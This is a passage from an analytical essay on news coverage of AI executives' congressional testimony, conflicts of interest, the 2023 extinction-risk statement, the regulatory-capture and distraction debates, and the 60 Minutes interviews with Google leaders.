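Molo also showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) gives the holdings' values at the end of 2025. The three largest, worth about $2.6 billion together, were $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which is trying to build a fusion power plant, $633 million in the payments company Stripe, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing.

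None of this is direct or indirect equity in OpenAI, so it doesn't contradict the Senate answer. It is a different kind of conflict of interest, because an executive with no shares in his own company can still profit from its decisions if he owns shares in its suppliers. A disclosure that covers only OpenAI stock would not reveal it.

Helion is the most important case. Altman testified that in late 2022, some months before the Senate hearing, he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with the company and vouched for the deal. In 2024, Helion signed an agreement to supply OpenAI with energy in the future. Altman said that he didn't sign it and was "recused from it on both sides", meaning that he had stepped back from the decision at each company. He left Helion's board in March 2026, while the two companies were discussing a larger deal.

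Molo saw an "obvious conflict" in OpenAI's 2024 agreement to use content from Reddit. Altman then had a large stake in Reddit, worth more than $600 million by the day the company went public that year. Altman replied that OpenAI's board was to approve any final terms and that other people had been in the room with him. He told the court more generally that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate, The Mendocino Voice reported. Disclosure to a board protects the company but helps the public only if someone publishes it.

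The size of a deal is a poor guide to the size of an executive's conflict of interest. Molo questioned Altman about a $10 billion computing agreement with the chip maker Cerebras, but his stake in the company was worth only $3.2 million. Forbes put Altman's fortune at $4 billion, and his stake in Helion was more than 500 times as large as the one in Cerebras. Reuters reported the value of both the Cerebras deal and his stake, so its readers could compare them.

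Four days before the cross-examination, James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, had written to Altman about possible conflicts of interest (House Oversight Committee, 2026). He asked for a briefing and documents going back to 2015, both by 22 May. He cited press reports that Altman had invested $375 million in Helion in 2021 and later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million at a valuation of roughly $35 billion. Reuters put Helion's existing private valuation at $5.4 billion. If the exhibit's $1.7 billion figure for Altman's stake was based on that lower valuation, the deal would have raised the stake's paper value to around $11 billion.

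Comer's letter is weaker evidence than the exhibit. Its footnotes cite Reuters and the *Wall Street Journal* for the allegations, so a newspaper that cites the congressional inquiry as confirmation may only be repeating other news reports. Comer did not raise the 2023 Senate answer. Ten state attorneys general, all Republicans, separately asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before its expected share offering. These requests show that officials thought the questions worth asking, though they may also have seen political advantage in them.

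### The second Senate hearing

On 8 May 2025, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee alongside Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, Michael Intrator of the data-centre company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Republicans now controlled the Senate, and the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, was preparing a bill to remove barriers to the use of AI. The best-known word from the hearing is Altman's "disastrous", and several people have misreported what he was describing.

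*Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025) contains the transcript. Cruz asked how harmful it would be to follow the EU and create a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." He then talked about computing power, research and data, and said that America could fall behind if its rules on training data were less competitive than other countries'. He was nervous about standards that came too early, but didn't mind a government body adopting ones the industry had worked out.

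So Altman was rejecting a requirement to get the government's approval before releasing a model. Cruz had phrased the question so that almost any business executive would agree. The introduction above the transcript describes what Altman rejected as proposals "requiring AI developers to vet their systems" before release, which makes it sound as if he objected to safety testing itself. The blogger Zvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, quoted this summary and asked whether the plan was for developers not to vet their systems at all. That was a fair response to the summary, but Altman hadn't suggested this. Later in the hearing he told Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado that outside testers were a "critical part" of OpenAI's process.

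Altman's other answers were more mixed than his famous one. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was sufficient. Altman said, "No, I think some policy is good," but added that he had become more afraid of it going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works." He told Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota that risk-based rules made sense to him. Maria Cantwell of Washington asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set AI standards. The other three witnesses said yes, but Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

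Altman also told Schatz that people who board an aeroplane want to trust it without testing it themselves. They can do so largely because regulators certify each type of airliner before it carries passengers, a system much closer to the one he had just called disastrous than to the one he preferred.

The licence Altman proposed in 2023 was itself a form of prior approval, so in practice he had moved from proposing government approval to opposing it. In 2025 he had the chance to tell Cruz that a narrow licence for the most dangerous models would be different, but he didn't. The two statements can still be reconciled if one stresses that the 2023 licence was meant for very capable future systems and that Cruz was asking about something heavy-handed. Altman had also warned in 2023 that an agency might slow America down and let China get ahead.

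His interests had changed as well. He told the committee that more than 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, and that OpenAI was helping to build Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project. He complained that European procedures were so slow that "not available in the EU" had become an in-joke at the company when it launched new features. A delay of several months would have cost OpenAI far more in 2025 than in 2023. He may have changed his mind because he learned more, as he told Schatz, or the company may simply have had more to lose, and the transcript is consistent with both explanations.

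He disclosed the interest himself while arguing that American companies needed to win on products as well as chips, adding, "obviously I'm talking my book a little bit", a trader's phrase for recommending what one already owns. Cain's experiments with coin jars are a reason not to be too reassured by such disclosure.

In his opening statement, Altman mentioned Helion as a company he had got to work on. He later told Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina that it was "hard to overstate" how important energy would be, and said he hoped for advanced nuclear power in the medium term. The exhibit with the $1.7 billion figure didn't appear for another year, but a reporter covering the hearing could have added that Altman was a major investor in Helion.

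### Coverage of the change in position

Lima-Strong called the hearing a "notable shift in posture" for executives such as Altman who had embraced regulation two years earlier, in 2023. That sentence, in the second paragraph, is the most useful in his introduction because it shows that the testimony is evidence about Altman as well as about AI policy. The summary of the "disastrous" answer a little further down is inaccurate.

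Two Fortune headlines about the hearing conveyed Altman's position in May 2025 but not that he had asked for a licensing agency in May 2023. Goldman's report on the day of the hearing led with his wish that regulation not slow America down in its race with China, though its opening sentence noted that he had last testified two years earlier. The next morning, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman goes to Washington to talk AI* (Goldman, 2025) reported a "friendly reception".

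On its own, the warning about China sounds like a technology executive's expert view of a race. Readers who also know about his 2023 testimony have an obvious reason to ask what changed his mind, and they can look for the answer in the technology, in Washington or in OpenAI's plans for growth. The comparison needn't embarrass him, since people should change their views when they learn something. A good story would have quoted his explanation to Schatz.

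Altman kept to the new position for at least another year. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in June 2026 he was urging Congress to pay for the Commerce Department to test AI, but not to require approval before release. A few months later, he called for slower development. A headline that mentioned only the testing would have made him sound as he had in 2023.

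### How the facts came out

Reporters covering the testimony on the day it was given in May 2023 could have found some of what emerged later, but it would be unfair to blame them for missing the rest.

| Fact | When it happened | When the public could learn it | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's requests on the AI Act | June to September 2022 | June 2023 | Freedom of information requests |
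| Altman's interest through Y Combinator | Before the 2023 hearing | March 2023, by Robison's account | Interviews |
| Altman's suggestion that OpenAI work with Helion | Late 2022 | May 2026 at the latest | Sworn testimony |
| The value of his stakes in nine business partners | End of 2025 | May 2026 | Court exhibit |
| His opposition to prior approval | May 2025 | The same day | Comparison of two hearings |

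Comparing the two hearings takes by far the least work of these methods. The 2023 testimony was public, and any reporter covering the 2025 hearing could have quickly searched it for the word "license". Reporters could have found the Y Combinator interest just by searching earlier interviews or asking a follow-up question about whether "no equity" included indirect holdings.

Documents take longer to get, and reporters can get them only where a law gives access. OpenAI, a private company, didn't have to show *Time* its lobbying papers, but the European Commission had to answer requests for its copies. A reporter who hears an executive ask one government for rules can therefore ask other governments what the company has told them. *Time* published the White Paper nine months after it was written, and in those months Altman became the best-known advocate of AI regulation in Washington.

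Sworn testimony and court exhibits are the hardest evidence to get, because reporters can't compel them. The list of nine companies became public because one of the world's richest men had a grievance against Altman and could afford to pursue it through a three-week trial. No lawsuit has exposed the outside investments of most other AI executives in the same detail. The fact that Altman's conflicts of interest are unusually well documented therefore doesn't mean they are larger than those of other executives.

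## The 2023 extinction statement and the dispute over motives

On 30 May 2023, two weeks after Altman's first Senate testimony, the San Francisco nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on AI risk. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did the heads of two rival developers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The warning was much starker than anything Altman had volunteered to the senators. Much of the argument that followed was about why the executives had signed, and it was still going on in 2026.

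### What the signers agreed to

The sentence contains no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, and it proposes no law. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the *New York Times* that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the details. He said that a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message".

The brevity also made the sentence easy to sign. In March 2023 more than 1,000 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. A pause would have cost the leading developers money, and Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign the letter. Hassabis told Sebastian Mallaby, whose book about him is *The Infinity Machine* (2026), that a pause was no use unless the whole world, including China, joined in. He thought hard about the May sentence too. He would have liked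 a second sentence about AI's benefits, but he wanted credible people to contradict those who saw no risk at all.

These are reasonable grounds. Still, a chief executive with no real worries could have signed the May sentence without giving up much, so the public learns less from that signature than it would have from one on the March letter.

The signatures of people with no product to sell are better evidence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. It also lists professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Hinton had left Google that month to speak more freely. The centre confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. Its list included executives from Microsoft and Google but no leaders from Meta, and CIO Dive, a trade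 news site, found nobody from Amazon or Hugging Face. The industry was therefore divided about the warning from the first day.

### How reporters presented the signers

The centre headed its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn". The *New York Times* called the signers "Industry Leaders", while DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) and IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) put the executives first. Each label was accurate for some of the signers, but readers have little reason to think about money when they see "scientists", and may not realise that university professors signed too when they see "CEOs".

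Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, said in his first sentence that the signers were building the technology. In the seventh paragraph he wrote that many of them were "furiously racing to build faster than their competitors". He called this an unusual position but didn't explore how the warning might help them. He reported Altman's support for licensing without explaining what a licence would do for OpenAI. He didn't name the sceptics he cited, and the person he interviewed was Hendrycks, who organised the statement. Hendrycks used the candor frame, describing the letter as a "coming-out" for leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. Roose usefully cautioned that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen".

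The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) has a neutral headline, but its web address contains the words "is it a marketing ploy", which suggests that an earlier headline asked that question. The article doesn't address it until the tenth of 12 paragraphs, which reports speculation by the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz that the campaign might be linked to executives' calls for regulation. The newspaper recalled that Facebook had asked for rules and was then included when lawmakers wrote them. The last paragraph quotes the paper's columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued that for someone like Altman "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy". The reporter also asked the centre who funded it, which neither of the other two reports did, and got no immediate reply.

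In June, CNN published the most critical of the three, Thorbecke's *Forget about the AI apocalypse. The real dangers are already here*. Thorbecke pointed out that executives were telling the public AI could cause extinction while racing to put it into products that reach billions of people. She asked three of the companies for comment, and only Microsoft answered in time. Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman, told her that some executives were probably "genuinely worried about what they have unleashed" and that others might want to draw attention away from nearer problems. The linguist Emily Bender thought the message to regulators was that "we're the only ones who understand how to rein it in".

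| Question | Roose | Los Angeles Times | Thorbecke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker identified as the maker? | Yes, first sentence | Yes | Yes |
| Financial interest? | Only as a race between competitors | As marketing, in the last paragraph | As a race to invest and deploy |
| Policy interest? | No | Yes, through Kantrowitz | Yes |
| First quotation from someone without the executives' stake | Hendrycks, paragraph 9 | Hinton, paragraph 8 | Marcus, paragraph 6 |
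| Check on the claim? | None | None | An expert's opinion |
| Dominant frame | Candor | Mixed | Lobbying |

Thorbecke did best on the executives' interests, but she never mentioned Hinton or Bengio, whose signatures were just as important. She described the remaining signers as "dozens of other AI researchers and business leaders", so a reader could easily conclude that only people with AI to sell were worried about extinction. Her headline also dismissed the danger, although nothing in the article showed that it was unreal.

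None of the three reported a company's fundraising. Anthropic had announced $450 million in new investment on 23 May, a week before the statement, and readers would have learned more about Amodei's position from one clause about it than they did from his job title.

### Elon Musk's warning and his rival company

Musk was Thorbecke's clearest example of an executive who warned about AI while building it. In April 2023 he told a television interviewer that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", and he also said he wanted to create a rival to Microsoft's and Google's AI. The *Los Angeles Times* noted that after the March letter came out, he was reportedly backing a ChatGPT competitor called TruthGPT.

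The timing was worse than either report suggested, because Musk started his company xAI in March 2023, the same month as the letter, according to a timeline published by OpenAI. OpenAI was fighting Musk in court when it published the timeline, so it had a reason to embarrass him, but the date a company was founded is easy to check. Unlike the extinction statement, the letter asked for something specific, a six-month halt to the largest models, which would have helped one of its best-known signers by giving his new company time to catch up.

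But Musk's fear looks real. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field, 2026) describes an email he sent Altman in November 2015 about the laboratory that became OpenAI. Musk wrote that if he truly believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". The email was private, and he was offering his own time and money. Despite its writer's dislike of Musk, PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* concludes that he was sincere at the time about founding OpenAI for the good of humanity.

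By 2017, two of Elon Musk's co-founders were worried that he would end up with "unilateral absolute control" over any human-level AI that OpenAI built, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They told him that although he claimed not to want such control, he had shown in negotiations that it was extremely important to him. Musk seems to have both feared the technology and wanted to be in charge of it, so a reporter who describes him as only candid or only self-interested will get him wrong.

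### Regulatory capture

Altman had conceded to the Senate that OpenAI could handle a regulatory burden that a smaller company couldn't, and critics who suspect regulatory capture start from that concession. Safety rules could be harder still on companies that release open models, which anyone can download and alter, because these companies can't supervise their users or take the model back. Talk of extinction makes lawmakers more willing to pass strict rules, so the largest closed developers gain from it even if nobody proves the danger.

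Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and once taught Altman, made this charge in October 2023. TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* quotes him as saying that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". According to Business Insider, he told the same interviewer that the companies hoped to use what he called a "bad idea" to bring about strict regulation.

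The same weekend, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in a post quoted by Futurism that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He predicted that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI, and that this would be the real catastrophe.

Hassabis denied it two days later in a CNBC interview, which NBC Chicago reprinted as *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*. He said he worried about present harms such as misinformation, misuse by criminals and others, and losing control of future systems. He didn't want to start the conversation "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". This explains why he would speak early, but not whether the rules he favoured would hurt open models. He came closer to that question with Mallaby, asking what would stop bad actors from obtaining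 and repurposing an open model. So Hassabis had a safety reason for wanting limits on open models, but those limits would also have burdened his competitors, and critics and defenders can agree on that effect while disagreeing about his motive.

LeCun had a stake as well. CNBC reported that Meta was one of the largest companies releasing open models and that DeepMind was advising the British government just before its AI summit, so readers could see roughly what each man was defending.

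The same charge came from the White House in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written in an essay that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. Sacks was also a venture capitalist, as Lee (2025) noted in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, and venture capitalists make money when start-ups do well. Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

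Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, answered Sacks by citing SB 53, a California bill that Anthropic had supported and that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. The bill exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. This is a good answer, because the bill can hardly crush start-ups that it exempts.

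His other argument was weaker. He wrote that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers and that "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us". But start-ups that train their own models compete with Anthropic, unlike the customers that build apps on its models. The exemption also doesn't help a company as large as Meta, so it doesn't answer LeCun's version of the complaint.

Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, warning that a federal agency would become "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reported Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Kahn himself argued that large restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants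 do, but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. His comparison separates whether a rule favours big companies from whether it is worth having anyway, two questions that the word "capture" tends to merge. A separate item in the same newsletter covered Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion and its plans to sell shares to the public, but Kahn did not connect either with the argument about Amodei's motives.

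By July 2026, the three signers' proposals were much more specific than the 2023 sentence. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared them that month. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release. Hassabis preferred a standards body that the industry would pay for and the government would oversee, with voluntary reviews at first. Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States. The risk of regulatory capture probably varies a good deal among the three plans. It looks greatest in Hassabis's, because the industry would pay for the body that reviews it. Exemptions for small companies would reduce the risk in all three.

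### Distraction from present harms

Some critics think the executives want to avoid rules rather than shape them. In their view, talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI products already do, such as discrimination, deepfakes and false information. Lawmakers could regulate these harms immediately, they say, at some cost to the companies.

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch supports this with a timeline. Documents on AI risk from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. Kayser-Bril also accuses Musk of using the same trick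 in 2013, when he promoted the hyperloop, an imaginary transport system, to derail plans for a high-speed railway in California.

The sequence suggests, but doesn't show, that the first event caused the later ones. OpenAI had already asked Brussels for lighter duties in 2022, before the extinction statement. Kayser-Bril also attributes the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, leaving out the scientists who signed it. And he presents the March letter as evidence of duplicity because none of the executives behind it paused, although the heads of the three leading developers had refused to sign it.

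*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) broke the distraction argument into premises and found most of them unsupported. It found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the boom in AI investment, for which ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Lawmakers had also kept working on present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the argument predicts. Swoboda and his co-authors accept that some distraction is possible. One of them, Risto Uuk, also had an interest in the dispute, because he worked for the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that organised the March letter.

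The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Each participant in the main groups read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's about present harms and a third's about benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and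 how large their impact would be.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right about individual readers, concern about present harms should have fallen. The table shows how the headlines changed ratings of present harms compared with the control group. P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for multiple tests.

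| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (P below 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

Only one result supports the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Every group in that experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

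This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers stop caring about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about politics. A participant can rate every danger highly, but a Senate committee with time for only one hearing has to choose a subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals while leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes also qualified her claim, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments measured people's opinions soon after a single reading, and did not test whether a warning has a different effect when it comes from an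 executive.

### The case for sincerity

The simplest explanation is that the executives believe their own warnings. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued for this in Obsolete in December 2024, partly on the grounds that other technology chiefs did not give similar warnings. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered "more hysterical". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose company had perhaps gained more from the AI boom than any other, compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it. Lovely also retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, in which Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to ask him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. Zuckerberg, who had a great deal to lose, therefore thought such warnings were bad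 for business.

Lovely's other argument is that some founders were afraid before they had anything to sell. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote the blog post that Senator Blumenthal later read aloud. This is probably the best evidence for his sincerity, because he had no AI product to promote at the time. His remark that June, when he was already planning an AI company, is less helpful. He said AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime ...".

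Emails disclosed in Musk's lawsuit show that Altman talked the same way in private. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that a project of their own would support regulation. In June he proposed making safety "a first-class requirement" at the new laboratory, Field reports. In October he suggested a safety board to act as a "second key" before the laboratory released anything dangerous.

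Private messages are usually more trustworthy than press releases because they aren't written for the public, but Altman's messages to Musk were still meant to persuade. He was asking Musk, who was very rich and well known for fearing AI, to fund an AI laboratory, and talking about danger was a good way to interest him. Musk's own emails are better evidence of sincerity because he was being asked for money. The exhibits also concern the founding of OpenAI, so they provide very little evidence of what Hassabis or Amodei believed at the time.

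Altman's later statements are hard to interpret. In November 2023, less than six months after he signed the extinction statement, he said in an interview, "I actually don’t think we’re all going to go extinct." Lovely points to growing pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators as a possible explanation, but allows that Altman may have changed his mind. If warnings were a reliable way to sell AI, Altman would have had little reason to soften his. A cynic would answer that OpenAI no longer needed the warnings because it already had its investors and engineers.

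In comments to CNN, Bender raised the obvious objection. If executives honestly believe they could bring about human extinction, "then why not just stop?" Executives usually reply, as Hassabis did about the pause, that others would carry on. This answer is coherent, since someone who thinks that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that a careless rival would raise this to 10%, can build it in good conscience. But nobody outside the company can check either number, and the conclusion is very convenient for the person who reaches it.

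### What the companies did about actual bills

A company's position on a bill is a better test of its motives than a signature, because a bill can impose obligations on the company. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risk from the largest models and which Lovely calls the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting in part that it overlooked the dangers of smaller models.

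OpenAI and Google's opposition to the bill weakens several theories about their motives. If they wanted strict regulation of any kind, they should have welcomed it. If their leaders were as worried as the 2023 statement implied, they needed a strong reason to fight a law about the danger they had named. People who suspect regulatory capture can still argue that the companies wanted rules that would burden their rivals, and that they opposed this bill because it was aimed at them instead. The companies could reply that a bill can have a good purpose and still be badly worded. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI and Google disliked being regulated, whatever their leaders feared.

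Anthropic, by contrast, supported SB 53 in 2025 and opposed a proposal in Congress to ban state AI laws for ten years, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Amodei also said that Anthropic had given up revenue by refusing to sell its services to companies under Chinese control. Anthropic gave something up by taking these positions, which counts in favour of his sincerity, but it may not have given up very much. It already published its own safety policy, so a law making large developers do the same required less change from it than from a competitor that had none. Keeping American chips out of Chinese data centres, which Anthropic also wants, would slow down some of its rivals.

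These records give reporters a reason to treat the signers separately. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the same statement on extinction risk, but their companies then took different sides on the laws that would have addressed that risk.

### Sincere and profitable

Even proof that an executive is sincere would not remove the conflict of interest. The executives' case usually combines two claims, that AI could be catastrophic and that careful people like themselves should therefore build it first. Altman made both in his May 2015 email, writing that since nobody could stop AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. The first claim has support from Hinton, Bengio and others who weren't selling a product. The second claim is the one that attracts investors, and it has much weaker evidence. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) reports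 that OpenAI's founders had presented themselves as an alternative to Google DeepMind, but that trial documents show power struggles soon consumed them.

Belief and profit can go together without anyone lying. If 100 researchers in 2015 honestly disagreed about how powerful AI would become, those who expected it to transform or destroy the world would be the most likely to start AI companies, and investors who shared that expectation would fund them. Ten years later, nearly all the heads of the leading companies would be believers. This would happen whether or not the belief was true, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. This is the knowledge bias that Eagly and her colleagues described, and a speaker's sincerity does not correct it.

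A reporter can include both the evidence of an executive's sincerity and the executive's business interest in one sentence. In May 2023, a reporter could have written, "Altman, who has written about the danger since 2015, wants the government to license the kind of model his company builds."

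## Interviews with the heads of Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In a long interview, a reporter can ask an executive what the company gains from a warning, and ask again if the answer is vague. But the reporter also depends more on the executive, who may be the only source. Sundar Pichai of Google and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind appeared on the CBS program "60 Minutes" in April 2023. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave Axios an interview in May 2025 and went on "60 Minutes" that November. Two claims from these interviews were specific enough for outsiders to check: that a Google model had learned Bengali without training in it, and that AI could soon eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs.

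### Six Google employees and no outsider

The program of 16 April 2023 showed Google's California headquarters, DeepMind's London laboratory and Bard, the chatbot Google had just released. The transcript, published by CBS News as *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, gives job titles for six speakers, all of whom worked for Google. The only dissent is one line near the end, in which unnamed critics argue that "the rush to AI comes too fast".

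The correspondent, Scott Pelley, told viewers that Google's parent company, Alphabet, was worth $1.3 trillion, that Google ran 90% of internet searches, and that Microsoft had challenged this business in February by linking its own search engine to a chatbot. But on air he never asked Pichai what Google hoped to gain from the interview. Two days later in Fortune, Fordyce and Murray (2023) described the interview as part of "a PR offensive" by a worried, "press-shy" company, with Pichai trying to take the more principled course by openly discussing the technology's shortcomings.

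Pelley's toughest question was why Google had "turned it loose on society" without fully understanding how the technology worked. Pichai replied that nobody fully understands the human mind either, and the broadcast moved on. Pelley also asked an easier, leading question, whether Google was releasing the technology slowly "so that society can get used to it." Pichai agreed that this was part of the reason, and Pelley later repeated the explanation as fact in his narration.

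The producers did check one thing, Bard's list of five recommended books about inflation. When they looked for the books some days later, none existed.

### The Bengali claim

Pelley told viewers that some AI systems were mysteriously teaching themselves skills. His example was a Google program that had adapted "on its own" after someone prompted it in Bengali, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, then said that with very little prompting "it can now translate all of Bengali".

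The next day Margaret Mitchell, who had once co-led Google's AI ethics team and now worked at Hugging Face, wrote on Twitter that the claim "appears to be a lie" (Mitchell, 2023). BuzzFeed News reported that the program was PaLM, the model underlying Bard, and that a paper by Google's own researchers put Bengali at 0.026% of PaLM's training data. The training data came to 780 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so about 200 million of them were Bengali.

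A model responds to a prompt by continuing the text, using what it learned in training, so a prompt doesn't teach it a language. A model trained on 200 million tokens of Bengali and far more English may well translate between them after seeing a few examples, even if nobody trained it specifically to translate. That result is interesting, but much less eerie than the one Pelley described.

Mitchell's word "lie" was probably too strong. The claim that the model had no training in Bengali came from Pelley's narration, not from anything Manyika said in the broadcast. The program's Twitter account repeated the claim, according to Fox News. Pelley may have misunderstood what Google's staff told him. Manyika's own statement was imprecise, since "all of Bengali" doesn't refer to any test or score. AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023) reported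 that the linguist Emily Bender also challenged that phrase.

Mitchell had interests of her own, since Google had fired her in 2021 and her new employer competed with it for attention and talent. This hardly affects her objection, because anyone could check the figure in the paper. Pelley's producers could have checked it too, or called a researcher outside Google, before the broadcast.

A CBS spokesperson told The Daily Beast that the clip was about PaLM rather than Bard, but didn't correct the error about the model's training. The sentence is still in CBS's transcript, which carries an editor's note that the text has been edited to match the video. On 21 April, Asia News Network's *Google's AI apparently learned Bangla without any training* (2023) attributed the whole claim to Manyika, presenting Pelley's narration as the executive's own statement. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at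 the Santa Fe Institute (not Margaret Mitchell), hoped that a journalist would use the CBS program as a case study in "how *not* to cover AI".

### Demis Hassabis as a source

"60 Minutes" introduced Hassabis by describing his degrees, his research and his chess ranking at 12, when he was second in the world for his age. Pelley asked him whether change would outstrip people's ability to adapt. Hassabis said "I don't think so" and called humans "an infinitely adaptable species". Earlier in the program, Pichai had said there seemed to be "a mismatch" between the pace of the technology and the pace at which institutions adapt, though he too was optimistic overall. The program didn't show either man responding to the other.

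Six weeks later, Hassabis signed the statement on extinction. Someone can worry about extinction and still expect people to cope with chatbots, but viewers who had seen only the April program would probably not have guessed that he was worried. Pelley didn't ask him about extinction on air.

In October 2023 Hassabis told the *Guardian* that the world should treat AI risk as seriously as the climate crisis. He wanted international bodies modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, and on CERN, the European physics laboratory. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reported this request, but also stated in its headline and first sentence that he believed the two risks are similar. The difference matters because climate scientists have long temperature records, and nobody has anything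 comparable for AI catastrophe.

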